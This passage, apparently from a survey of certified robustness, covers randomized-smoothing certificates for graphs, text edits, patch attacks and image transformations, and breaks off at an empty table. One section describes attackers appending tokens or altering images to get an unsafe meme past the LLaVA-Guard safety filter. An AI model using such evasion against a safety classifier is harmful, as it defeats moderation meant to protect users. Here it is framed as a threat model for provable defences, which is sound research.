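The same grouping speeds up the certificate for random replacement. On ImageNet, Bojchevski and colleagues matched the certified accuracies of Lee and colleagues with a calculation that took 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days.

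The next table gives the average number of attribute changes certified per node on Cora-ML, for attacks that only delete words or only add them. Each figure comes from a million noisy copies.

| Noise | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Flip every entry with probability 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Random ablation, 20% of entries kept | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
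| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

An average abstract contains about 50 of the dictionary words. A certificate for ten deletions covers removing any ten words across the abstracts in the network, including those of the papers a node cites.

Links are harder to protect than words, and added links are the hardest. A typical paper has only six links, so a few false citations to papers on another topic can change its label. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the three kinds of graph network they tested is really robust, especially to changes in the links. They suggest noise that only deletes links (p₊ = 0), which certifies many more deletions. This helps if an attacker has already added links to the graph the system receives, because the original graph is then a few deletions away, and a certificate that covers those deletions guarantees that the paper would get the same label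 there.

### Replacing and masking words

In text, the usual attack replaces words with synonyms. One such attack reduced the accuracy of the language model BERT from 91% to 20.1% on IMDB film reviews. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies against an attacker who may replace any number of words in a text, but only with synonyms from a fixed list. Two words count as synonyms if their vectors in a standard word-embedding table have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The certificate does not cover insertions or deletions.

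The noise replaces each word with one drawn uniformly from that word's set of up to K substitutes, a wider set than the attacker's list. If the attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the two words' substitute sets still largely overlap. The overlap bound Δ is 1 minus the product of the attacked words' overlaps, using the synonym with the least overlap for each word. For example, if ten words each keep 98 of their 100 substitutes, the product is 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82. Δ is then 0.18, and the certificate requires p_A − p_B to exceed 0.37.

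A word's substitutes are up to K of its nearest neighbours among the words it can reach through a chain of synonyms. If a group of words linked this way has no more than K members, they all have the same substitutes, so swapping one for another doesn't change the vote. A larger K makes this more common but also garbles the text more. On IMDB, with a small convolutional network, K = 20 gave 88.5% accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy, K = 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and K = 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

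The best earlier certificates, which pass ranges of word vectors through the network, reached 79.7% certified accuracy on IMDB. They do not work for BERT, for which Ye and colleagues certified 87.4%. On Amazon reviews, Ye and colleagues certified only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for the earlier method.

A defender seldom knows the attacker's synonym list. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for this list by hiding randomly chosen words behind a mask symbol. The attacker may replace up to r words with anything, including misspellings, but can't change the number of words. The argument is the same as for random ablation of pixels. If four words of a 40-word text are left visible, five changed words are all hidden in 57% of the masked copies, so the overlap bound requires a vote share above 0.93.

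Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the news texts in AGNEWS against changes to any five words, and more than half of the single sentences from film reviews in SST2 against changes to any two. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same masking to models that rank documents for a search query.

Changing two words can reverse the meaning of a short review. A certificate that allows any two words to change guarantees the same label even when "brilliant" becomes "dreadful", though the label should then change. The synonym certificate covers only replacements that should preserve the meaning, but it gives no guarantee if the attacker uses words outside the synonym list.

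### Edits that change the length

Inserting one word at the start of a text shifts every later word, so a certificate that compares texts position by position treats the insertion as a change to nearly every word. The edit distance between the two texts, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, is only one.

*RS-Del* (2023) certifies against edits by deleting each token (a word, part of a word or a byte) with a fixed probability p_del. The base classifier receives the remaining tokens joined together, without gap markers. The exact Neyman-Pearson calculation appears intractable for edit distance, so the proof uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both the clean and the attacked sequence. When the noise deletes every token outside this common part, the noisy copies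 of the two sequences have the same distribution.

Suppose p_del is 0.9 and the base classifier returns A on 80% of the noisy copies of the string CAT.

| Edit | Attacked string | Common part | Lower limit on A's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | SCAT | CAT | p_del · p_A | 0.72 |
| Deletion | AT | AT | 1 − (1 − p_A)/p_del | 0.78 |
| Substitution | CUT | CT | p_A − (1 − p_del) | 0.70 |

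For the insertion, the noise removes the S in 90% of the copies, and those copies have the same distribution as copies of CAT. Substitution is the worst case because the old letter and the new one both lie outside the common part. For r edits of any kind, A keeps its majority if

p_A − (1 − p_del^r) > ½.

The overlap bound applies here too, with Δ = 1 − p_del^r. At a vote share of 0.95, a deletion rate of 0.9 certifies 5 edits and a rate of 0.99 certifies 59. Only long sequences remain recognisable after losing 99% of their tokens. Fixed-rate deletion has worked for detecting malicious programs, where the tokens are bytes, and for some language tasks.

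### A deletion rate that follows the length

A single rate is a compromise when some texts are much longer than others. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the number of tokens n:

deletion rate = max(p_min, 1 − k/n).

For texts above a certain length, the base classifier thus receives about k tokens on average. With k = 20, a 200-token text loses 90% of its tokens and a 1,000-token text loses 98%. At a vote share of 0.95, the certificate covers 5 substitutions in the first text and 29 in the second.

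An attacker who inserts or deletes tokens changes the sequence's length and therefore the deletion rate, so a proof for one fixed rate no longer applies. Huang and colleagues' certificate accounts for this change.

1. For a given r, list every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r.
2. For each combination, calculate the length of the attacked text, which determines its deletion rate.
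3. Group the noisy copies by how many tokens of the common part survive. Under two different rates, the likelihood ratio depends only on this number.
4. Fill the groups in order of ratio to find the lowest share A could have, and do the reverse for the runner-up.
5. Increase r until some combination lets the runner-up catch up.

The certificate covers every deletion rate the system could use on an attacked text, so it needs no memory like ANCER's. A small change in the deletion rate leaves the distributions of noisy copies largely overlapping, unlike a small change in the Gaussian noise level of an image. For example, inserting ten tokens into a 1,000-token text lowers the expected number of surviving original tokens from 20 to 19.8, while the standard deviation of that number across copies is about 4.4.

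Huang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on restaurant and film reviews, spam and unreliable news, using 4,000 samples per certificate. A variant also tunes the expected number of tokens kept for each range of text lengths. Together, the two raised the average certified radius by more than 50% over fixed-rate deletion and masking, and lost at most two points of accuracy on clean texts. The gains were largest for long texts.

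They also report that the median number of texts inside the certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A few more substitutions are enough to produce growth this large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, going from 5 to 10 substitutions in a 200-token text multiplies the number of possible texts by about 10³⁰.

The number of edits also does not measure how much a text's meaning changes, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Inserting "not" is one edit and can reverse the meaning of a review. A faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word and fall outside any certified radius.

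### Text and images in one certificate

Bojchevski and colleagues certified a graph's links and attributes together. They grouped the noisy versions of each by likelihood ratio, then paired every group for links with every group for attributes. Gaussian noise on images gives a continuous range of likelihood ratios, so Delattre and colleagues needed a different calculation to certify text and images together.

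Certifying the text and the image separately does not certify against an attack on both. Suppose class A has a vote share of 0.9, the text noise masks a certain word in 70% of copies, and the image noise has standard deviation σ. Changing that word can lower A's share to 0.6, and so can an image change with an L2 norm of 1.03σ. Neither change alone can remove A's majority, but together they can lower its share to 0.36.

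The joint certificate multiplies the likelihood ratios of the text and the image and applies one threshold to the product. For each noisy text, the worst-case region in image space has a flat boundary, as in the proof for Gaussian noise, and the region is larger for texts with a lower likelihood ratio. A one-dimensional search finds the threshold at which the whole region's clean probability is p_A. The search runs once for every text attack within the budget, or only once per budget if the noise treats all tokens alike.

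Delattre and colleagues tested the certificate on LLaVA-Guard, a model that decides whether an image and its text are safe. They chose 400 memes that the model flagged as unsafe even though it accepted the image and the text separately. To get the meme accepted, the attacker may append up to d tokens to the text and change the image by a limited L2 distance. The averages below are for the 100 examples where at least one method gave a certificate.

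| Smoothing | Image radius (L2) | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both, one certificate | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 |

Against an attacker who can replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to 0.33 tokens for the joint certificate and 1.02 for text alone. Certifying one example took about 500 seconds on a high-end GPU.

These figures depend on an unusually low decision threshold. The smoothed filter reports "unsafe" if more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies are flagged, rather than half. The text noise replaces each token with probability 0.25, so the attacker's token survives in three quarters of the copies. Under a majority vote, a single appended token could overturn even a unanimous result. The low threshold makes the certificates possible, but the filter also blocks a harmless input if the base model wrongly flags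 one in 20,000 of its noisy copies. The certificate covers only "unsafe" verdicts, so it doesn't limit these false alarms.

Models that write free text pose another problem because there are no fixed labels to vote on. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) have a second language model sort the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, or into groups with the same meaning. They apply the noise and the certificate only to the image, and leave changes to the words of the prompt for future work.

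Seferis and colleagues correct for the second model's mistakes. If it mislabels answers with probability e and labels a share q of them harmless, the true harmless share is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). When q is above one half and e is below it, the true share is at least q, so the usual radius holds even if e is unknown. This proof assumes that the model makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate. If it labelled 20% of harmful answers harmless and never labelled a harmless answer harmful, a measured share of 55% would mean a true share of only 44%. The certificate would still hold for the second model's labels, but most of the answers would be harmful.

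## Hiding blocks and bands against patch attacks

A patch attacker picks one contiguous region of an image and can set its pixels to any values. The defender knows the region's maximum size, usually a square of m by m pixels, but not its location. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) cites an attack called LaVAN that reduced a network's ImageNet accuracy to 0% with a 42-by-42-pixel square on 299-by-299-pixel images, about 2% of the picture.

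Defences without a proof have done badly against patch attacks. Chiang and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the leading practical defence against patches of that size to 14% on ImageNet. Their 2020 paper also gave the first certified patch defence, which passes ranges of possible pixel values through the network. Against 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, it certified 30.3% of images, but it classified only 47.8% of clean images correctly.

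An attack on an m by m patch is also an L0 attack on m² pixels, so random ablation, which hides all but a few scattered pixels, can be used to certify against it. But for a 5 by 5 patch, that certificate has to hold for any 25 pixels, and on CIFAR-10 it certified at most 13.3% of images. Keeping neighbouring pixels works better because the attacked pixels are also neighbours. On a CIFAR-10 image, 128 scattered pixels include at least one pixel of a given 5 by 5 patch about 97% of the time. A column four pixels wide also contains 128 pixels, but only a quarter of the possible columns touch the patch.

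### Counting the positions a patch can touch

Levine and Feizi's method shows the base classifier one piece of the image at a time and hides the rest. The piece is either a band (a full-height column s pixels wide or a full-width row s pixels high) or a square block with side s. An image of w by h pixels has only w column positions and w·h block positions, so the method can run the base classifier on all of them and count the votes exactly, as with splitting noise.

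Suppose a patch covers columns i to i + m − 1 and a band covers columns x to x + s − 1. They overlap exactly when x is between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1, inclusive, which gives m + s − 1 starting positions for the band. Bands that run off one edge of the image continue at the other, so this count is the same wherever the patch lies. A block overlaps the patch exactly when this condition holds both horizontally and vertically, which gives (m + s − 1)² positions.

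As with a fixed partition of the pixels, each changed vote can narrow the winner's lead by two, so the label is certified if

lead > 2(m + s − 1) for bands, or lead > 2(m + s − 1)² for blocks.

If a 224-pixel image is split into bands 19 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 bands, so the winner must lead by more than 100 votes to certify the label. If the winner has 150 votes and the runner-up 45, the attack can at worst change this to 100 against 95, and the label stays the same. These votes certify any patch up to 34 pixels wide. Even a unanimous vote certifies no patch wider than about 93 pixels.

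On CIFAR-10, with 5 by 5 patches, Levine and Feizi certified 50.4% of their validation images when they sampled columns at random and 57.4% when they counted the votes from all 32. Exact counting also lets the base classifier abstain, or vote for several labels at once, without extra sampling error. In their method, a band votes for every label whose score is above a threshold, and the proof still holds because a band the patch touches can change any label's count by at most one. Voting this way raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2% on MNIST, where many bands are entirely black, and by less than a percentage point on CIFAR-10.

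On the test sets, band smoothing certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 83.8% clean accuracy. Chiang and colleagues' method did better on MNIST, certifying 60.4% of images to band smoothing's 52.4%, but they thought it unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Band smoothing did scale to ImageNet, but it certified only 13.9% of images against 42-pixel patches, at 44.6% clean accuracy.

### Why bands can beat blocks

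A block usually shows more pixels than a band with the same risk of touching the patch, but bands certified more images. The table gives the best setting of each for 5 by 5 patches, measured on validation images.

| | Visible pixels | Positions touched | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | |
| Column, 2 wide | 56 | 21% | 53.2% |
| Block, 8 by 8 | 64 | 18% | 44.0% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
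| Column, 4 wide | 128 | 25% | 58.1% |
| Block, 12 by 12 | 144 | 25% | 56.1% |

So the advantage of columns over blocks must come from what the pixels show. A column runs the full height of the image, so it crosses the object wherever their horizontal positions overlap, while a block may land entirely on background. That is probably why the gap is wide on MNIST, where the margins are black, and narrow on CIFAR-10, where the object often fills the frame. The direction of the band also matters, as rows reached 45.3% certified accuracy on MNIST, eight points less than columns.

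The same pattern appears on ImageNet. A block with a side of 75 pixels touches a 32-pixel patch in 22.4% of positions, almost the same share as a 19-pixel band, and shows about a third more pixels. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, searched over block sizes and found that blocks were up to five points behind columns in certified accuracy with their largest transformer. Blocks also require far more computation, because a 224-pixel image has 50,176 block positions but only 224 column positions.

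### Transformers that skip the hidden part

Salman and colleagues kept the certificate but replaced the base classifier with a vision transformer. Levine and Feizi had used ResNets, convolutional networks that combine neighbouring pixels layer by layer and so do most of their computation on the hidden part of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. Every layer can relate any token to any other.

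Once the tokens carry their positions, the program can delete those from fully hidden squares and process only the rest. With 16-pixel squares, a 224-pixel image has 196 tokens, and a 19-pixel band touches 28 of them, or 42 if it straddles three columns of squares. Deleting the hidden tokens hardly changed the accuracy on single bands. Part of a transformer's work grows with the square of the number of tokens and the rest grows in proportion to it, so running time falls at least roughly in proportion to the width of the band.

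The next table gives the ImageNet results, with bands 19 pixels wide unless stated otherwise. The patches cover 1%, 2% and 3% of the image, equivalent to squares with sides of about 23, 32 and 39 pixels. The time is for 1,024 images.

| Base classifier | Clean | 1% | 2% | 3% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no smoothing | 76.1% | – | – | – | 0.67 s |
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 s |
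| ViT-S (similar size) | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 s |
| ViT-B (larger) | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 s |
| ViT-B, 37-pixel bands at test time | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 58.7 s |
| ViT-B, every tenth band | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 3.2 s |

Against 2% patches, the small transformer's certified accuracy was 13 points higher than the ResNet's at equal band width. Part of this gap came from the band width rather than the architecture, because the ResNet needed wider bands than anyone had tried. When Salman and colleagues also trained it on 37-pixel bands, its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%, six points below the best small transformer.

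On ImageNet, wider bands at test time raised clean accuracy by four points and barely lowered certified accuracy. This is surprising because a 37-pixel band touches a 32-pixel patch in 68 positions instead of 50, which raises the required lead from 100 votes to 136. The votes evidently became consistent enough to offset the larger requirement. On CIFAR-10 they did not, and certified accuracy dropped steeply for columns wider than four pixels.

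With only every tenth band, the large transformer takes about five times as long to run as an ordinary ResNet-50. The reported 36.9% for 32-pixel patches may be too high. It equals the figure for 23-pixel patches, which is consistent with counting five touched bands for both sizes. But the image width of 224 is not a multiple of ten, so the spacing is uneven where the bands wrap round the edge. If the bands start at columns 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 220, a 32-pixel patch at the left edge touches six of them, starting at 0, 10, 20, 30, 210 and 220. The safer figure is then 31.4%, which Salman and colleagues report for 39-pixel patches, where the usual count gives six.

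### Masking the patch instead

*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) sorts the leading certified patch defences for large images into derandomized smoothing and pixel masking. Unlike smoothing, masking leaves most of the image visible and covers one region at a time to try to hide the patch.

PatchGuard, published in 2021, uses a network that scores small areas of the image separately, so a patch can corrupt only the scores in one window. It masks a suspicious window before adding up the remaining scores. It was as fast as the strided transformer in the table above, at 3.05 seconds per 1,024 images, but its guarantee doesn't cover patches larger than the mask. In the comparison by Salman and colleagues, a model built for 1% patches certified 32.3% of ImageNet images at that size and none at 2%.

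PatchCleanser (2022) works with any classifier and masks the pixels themselves. Its masks are arranged so that at least one of them covers the patch completely, wherever it is. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, describe the procedure in this way:

1. Classify the image without a mask, then under each single mask.
2. If a mask changes the label, add every possible second mask to it. If the changed label survives them all, return it.
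3. If no changed label survives, return the label of the unmasked image.

A clean image is certified if the classifier gives it the same label, A, under every pair of masks. The defense then returns A for any attacked version too. The mask that covers the patch makes the attacked image identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the label is A and stays A under every second mask. A wrong label cannot survive step 2, because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the label to A. If the unmasked attacked image has a wrong label, the covering mask changes it to A, which survives step 2 and becomes the answer. If the unmasked label is already A, no other label survives and step 3 returns A.

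As in smoothing, the proof works for any classifier, but the classifier must meet a stricter requirement. With 19-pixel bands and a 32-pixel patch, smoothing can still certify a label when as many as 61 of the 224 votes are wrong. With masking, a single error voids the certificate. If the masks take six positions in each direction, they must be 64 pixels wide to cover every 32-pixel patch, and the classifier must be right on all 630 pairs of different masks. An ordinary classifier can often do this because two such masks hide at most 16% of the image, whereas a 19-pixel band shows only 8.5% of it.

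Masking is more accurate in practice. The next table compares defences against 32-pixel patches on ImageNet. VOT, a smoothing defence, and PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, both date from 2024. The last column gives the share of images for which the defence guarantees a certificate even after the attack.

| | Clean | Certified | Certified after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% | – |
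| VOT (smoothing) | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchGuard, 2% model | 54.6% | 26.0% | – |
| PatchCURE (masking) | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert (masking) | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues ran VOT, PatchCURE and MRCert on the same base model, so PatchCURE's twelve-point lead over VOT comes from the defence, not a better network.

However, masking takes more computation than smoothing. Zhou and colleagues report that certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set takes 38 to 40 hours with PatchCleanser, and 34 hours with MRCert on one consumer graphics card. The MRCert time is about 2.4 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 seconds for the smoothed ViT-B on a faster card. With masking, certifying an image takes more computation than labelling it, because labelling needs the second masks only where a first mask has changed the label. Smoothing gets both the label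 and the certificate from the same model runs.

### Certifying an image that may already be attacked

Test-set certificates start from a clean image, but a deployed system's input may already have been attacked. The two kinds of defence differ in this setting, and certified accuracy doesn't measure the difference.

A smoothing certificate issued for an attacked image is useful because it also covers the clean original, as with graphs that already contain false links, but it is hard to get. With a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel bands, the attack may already have reduced the winner's lead by 100 votes, and the remaining lead must still exceed 100. The image is therefore guaranteed a certificate after the attack only if its clean lead exceeded 200, which allows at most 11 wrong votes out of 224.

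PatchCleanser and PatchCURE can never certify an image whose patch has changed the base model's prediction. Masking the patch restores the original label, so the predictions under pairs of masks cannot all match the label of the unmasked image. The system returns the right label, but the user cannot know that it is guaranteed.

*MRCert* proves a guarantee for both cases by changing the number of masks. Adding a patch to an attacked image can leave it with two patches, so the defence has to recover from two. It tries the following in order:

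1. If every pair of masks leaves the label of the unmasked image unchanged, return that label.
2. Otherwise look for one mask whose label survives any two further masks, and return that label.
3. Otherwise look for two masks whose joint label survives any two further masks.
4. If none exist, return the label of the unmasked image.

An unattacked image gets a certificate if its label stays the same under every set of three masks. If a patch has changed the label, a certificate requires one mask under which the label stays the same when any three more are added. A clean image whose label stays the same under every set of four masks meets both conditions, whatever one patch does to it. This is because the mask that covers the patch produces the same image as it would without the attack, and the label then stays the same under any three more masks.

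Testing sets of four masks is a demanding requirement, and this affects the results. Against 16-pixel patches on ImageNet, MRCert certifies 57.8% of clean images and guarantees a certificate after the attack for 38.7%, compared with 50.9% and 30.5% for VOT. Against 32-pixel patches, MRCert falls slightly behind VOT on clean images and far behind PatchCURE.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images with real patches. Of the 16-pixel patches that fooled the base model, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none. PatchCURE returned the right label more often overall (67.6% against 62.4%), and the gap grew at 32 pixels (62.2% against 49.0%). PatchCURE is therefore the better choice for someone who needs only the right answer, but someone who must decide automatically whether to trust an answer has a reason to choose MRCert.

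A certificate proves only that the label matches the one the system would give the clean image. If that label is wrong, the system may certify the mistake. The proof assumes that the input is clean or altered by one patch no larger than the masks allow for.

### Filters that come without a proof

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) puts a filter in front of a smoothed vision transformer. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its surroundings, in windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels, to remove a patch before the program cuts out the bands. The tests used ImageNet, with LaVAN patches placed in the corners. With one patch covering 1% of the image, the paper reports 53.2% robust accuracy, compared with 43.8% for a smoothed transformer without the filter. With four such patches, the figures are 46.3% and 31.2%.

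These results are empirical, although the definition of "robust accuracy" uses Levine and Feizi's test that the lead must exceed twice the overlap. That test assumes that a patch cannot affect a band it does not touch, which is no longer true after filtering. A 7-pixel window spreads the patch's influence three pixels beyond its edge, and adding six to m would fix that. But the weights in the median also depend on an attention map, a measure of which parts of the image the network relies on. A patch can change this map anywhere, and no theorem in *Filtered-ViT* bounds the change.

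The reported 46.3% also could not be a certificate against four patches in arbitrary places, at least with 19-pixel bands. Four 23-pixel patches can touch 164 of the 224 bands, so a certificate would require a lead of 328 votes, but there are only 224 votes. Clean accuracy falls from 85.1% to 79.8% as the number of patches rises from one to four. Khanal and colleagues measure it on images without patches, so the number of patches should make no difference to a fixed model, and they do not explain the drop.

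Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) give no certificates in *STRAP-ViT*. Their defence compares each token's distribution of values with that of clean images, picks out the most unusual tokens and applies random transformations to them. It needs no training, and they report accuracy within two to three points of clean accuracy under four known attacks. The random transformations are meant to make it hard for an attacker who knows the defence to design a patch with ordinary-looking tokens, but nothing rules this out.

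### Size, number and shape of the patches

Smoothing works fairly well when the patch size is unknown. The votes do not depend on m, so one run gives the largest patch that the lead can withstand, and the designer can choose the band width without knowing the attacker's limit. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi found that the best column width did not seem to depend on the patch size. Masking defences have to fix the size first. Larger masks protect against larger patches but hide more of the image, whatever the actual patch size. PatchGuard's model for 3% patches certified 19.7% of ImageNet images against 1% patches, compared with 32.3% for its 1% model.

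Several patches are much harder to defend against than one, for both band voting and masking. Two patches far apart can touch 2(m + s − 1) bands, so with 19-pixel bands, two 32-pixel patches require a lead of more than 200 votes, and three such patches cannot be certified. Masking needs two masks to cover two patches and two more to reject wrong labels, so the classifier must be right under every set of four. Zhou and colleagues report that neither VOT nor PatchCURE certified any 224-pixel image against two patches of 48 pixels or more. They sketch an extension of MRCert to N patches that requires agreement under 2N masks, but leave its proof and implementation to future work.

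For patches of other shapes, a column certificate depends on how many columns the patch spans. A strip 32 pixels wide running the full height of the image touches 50 bands, as a 32-pixel square does, so the same certificate covers it. A 32-pixel square turned by 45 degrees is about 46 pixels wide, which raises the required lead from 100 to 128. A strip five pixels high running the full width of the image touches every column, so no vote can certify against it.

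Row bands would handle that strip easily, since it touches only 23 of the 224 possible bands of width 19. But row and column certificates cannot be combined for one system, for the same reason that certificates from different kinds of noise cannot. Blocks are a compromise, since a block with a side of 75 pixels touches a full-length strip five pixels thick in 35% of positions, whichever way the strip runs. A lead above 71% of the votes then certifies the label. A mask defence can also cover such a strip if its set includes masks of that shape, although each added mask gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake.

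The threat model excludes small changes to the whole image, because they reach every band. Levine and Feizi tested their CIFAR-10 classifier with a small L-infinity attack, against which it had no guarantee. Its accuracy was lower than that of an undefended network, though not dramatically.

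## Smoothing over the parameters of a transformation: brightness, blur and translation

Brightening an image changes every pixel, although the attacker chooses only one number. Adding 0.4 to all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image changes it by an L2 distance of 155, far more than any certificate based on pixel noise can cover. In *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), shifting the brightness of test images by up to 40% of the range from black to white reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet network from 74.4% to 18.4%.

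Adding noise to the attacker's parameters instead of the pixels avoids this problem. The system applies the attacker's transformation to the image many times, each time with a random parameter, and returns the base classifier's most common prediction. The certificate then covers a range of parameters, such as all brightness shifts up to 0.3, however large the pixel changes are.

### When two changes equal one

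Write φ(x, α) for the image x after a transformation with parameter α. The certificate is exact if applying the transformation twice is the same as applying it once with the parameters added:

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, α + β).

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a short proof that the Gaussian radius then applies to the parameters.

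1. Fix the clean image x, and let h(z) be the label that the base classifier gives to φ(x, z). This makes h a function of the parameter alone.
2. On the clean image with random parameter ε, the base classifier returns h(ε).
3. On the attacked image φ(x, α), the system applies the random transformation on top of the attack. By the condition above, the base classifier returns h(α + ε).
4. The attack has therefore only shifted the noise by α. The ordinary certificate holds for any base classifier, including h, so the label stays the same while ‖α‖₂ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

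For brightness noise with σ = 0.3 and a vote share of 0.9, the radius is 0.3 × 1.28 = 0.384. A brightness shift of up to 98 steps on the 8-bit scale cannot change the label.

The number of pixels does not appear in the formula because h has only one input, so the dimension limit that weakens L-infinity certificates doesn't apply. But the certificate covers only images that are exact brightness shifts of the original. It doesn't cover an attacker who brightens the picture and also alters one pixel, unless the system adds noise to the pixels as well.

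The TSS (transformation-specific smoothing) framework requires only that the combined parameter be a smooth, invertible function of β that depends on α, such as the sum α + β. Transformations that meet this condition are called resolvable. The attack then turns the noise into another known distribution, and the Neyman-Pearson argument compares it with the original. Li and colleagues classify brightness, contrast, Gaussian blur, translation and combinations of these as resolvable. Rotation and scaling are not, because they resample the image on the pixel grid. *GSmooth* (2022) objects that the class covers only simple transformations and excludes most complex changes to an image.

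### Brightness and contrast

Two brightness shifts add, so the radius above applies directly. A contrast change multiplies every value by a factor. If we write the factor as e^k, the exponents of successive changes add, so Gaussian noise on k gives a certificate of the same form.

Combining contrast and brightness changes is harder. Li and colleagues define the joint change as e^k(x + b). Applying a second change with parameters k' and b' gives the combined parameters k + k' and b + e^(−k)·b'. An attacker who raises the contrast therefore also shrinks the brightness noise, measured on the original image's scale. The certificate handles these two effects one after the other.

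Suppose both parameters receive noise with standard deviation 0.4 and the vote share is 0.95. The attacker raises the contrast by 20% and uses b = 0.2.

1. The brightness noise now acts as if its standard deviation were 0.33. Narrower noise puts more weight near zero, so the worst base classifier is wrong exactly there. The share of A can drop from 0.95 to 0.94.
2. The attack also shifts both parameters. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is 0.18/0.4 = 0.46 for contrast and 0.2/0.33 = 0.6 for brightness, which combine to 0.75. The share of A can then drop to 0.79, so the label is safe.

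To certify a whole range of contrast and brightness changes, the program needs to check only the largest brightness shift at the two extreme contrast settings.

### Blur, which cannot be undone

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, weighted by a bell curve. Two blurs in a row equal one blur whose variance is the sum of their variances, so the variance is an additive parameter. It can't be negative, since no blur sharpens an image, so the noise must be one-sided. Li and colleagues found that the exponential distribution works best.

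If the noise variance is exponential with mean m, an attack with blur variance α moves the start of the distribution from 0 to α. Blurs weaker than α can no longer occur, and all the others become more likely by the same factor, e^(α/m). The worst base classifier wastes its votes for A on the weak blurs. The other labels can then grow from 1 − p_A to (1 − p_A)·e^(α/m), which gives the radius

R = −m · log(2(1 − p_A)).

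This is the L1 formula for Laplace noise with m in place of the scale b. For the same standard deviation, m is √2 times as large as b, so one-sided noise certifies a radius 41% larger. This gain comes from knowing that the attacker can move the parameter in only one direction.

For other one-sided noise with a log-concave density, the same reasoning gives the distance from the noise's median to its p_A-quantile. The table compares three kinds of noise at a standard deviation of 1.

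| Vote share p_A | Uniform from 0 | Folded Gaussian | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 0.95 | 1.56 | 2.13 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 3.15 | 3.91 |

A folded Gaussian is the absolute value of Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues trained networks with each kind of noise at equal variance, and exponential noise gave the largest average certified radius on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Blur evidently leaves vote shares high enough for the exponential's heavier tail to help, unlike in the L1 experiments, where uniform noise did best.

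The one-sided certificate protects a clean image against later blurring, but it is much weaker for an image that may already be blurred. Votes on such an image don't show how the base classifier would treat the sharper copies that the original could have produced, so the original's label is certain only if α is below m·log(2p_A). With m = 10 and a vote share p_A of 0.9, this limit is 5.9, compared with 16.1 for a clean image. Brightness smoothing avoids this problem because an unclipped shift can be reversed.

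### Translation

Two whole-pixel shifts of an image are exactly equivalent to a single shift by their sum if the pixels that leave on one side return on the other. Li and colleagues draw a Gaussian shift, round it to whole pixels and fill the border with a mirror image of the picture. They state that these shifts are also additive, and that shifts with black borders are not. However, shifts with ordinary mirror padding do not seem to be additive either. If a row of pixels 1, 2, 3 moves one place to the right, the 3 drops out, and moving the row back cannot restore it. Their translation results therefore depend on how the implementation treats the borders, and warrant some caution.

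Smoothing is also less necessary for translation, because the number of whole-pixel shifts is finite. About 31,400 shifts move an image by at most 100 pixels, so testing them all on an ordinary network takes fewer runs than the 100,000 that smoothing uses. Enumeration works with any border. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, VeriVis, a 2017 method based on enumeration, certified 43.2% of ImageNet images, while smoothing certified 50.0%.

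### Certified accuracy

Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset, with 100,000 samples per image and a failure probability of 0.001. The table gives the certified accuracy, the smoothed classifier's accuracy under the strongest attacks they ran, and an ordinary network's accuracy under the same attacks. Blur limits are variances, so 36 means a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 6 pixels.

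| | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
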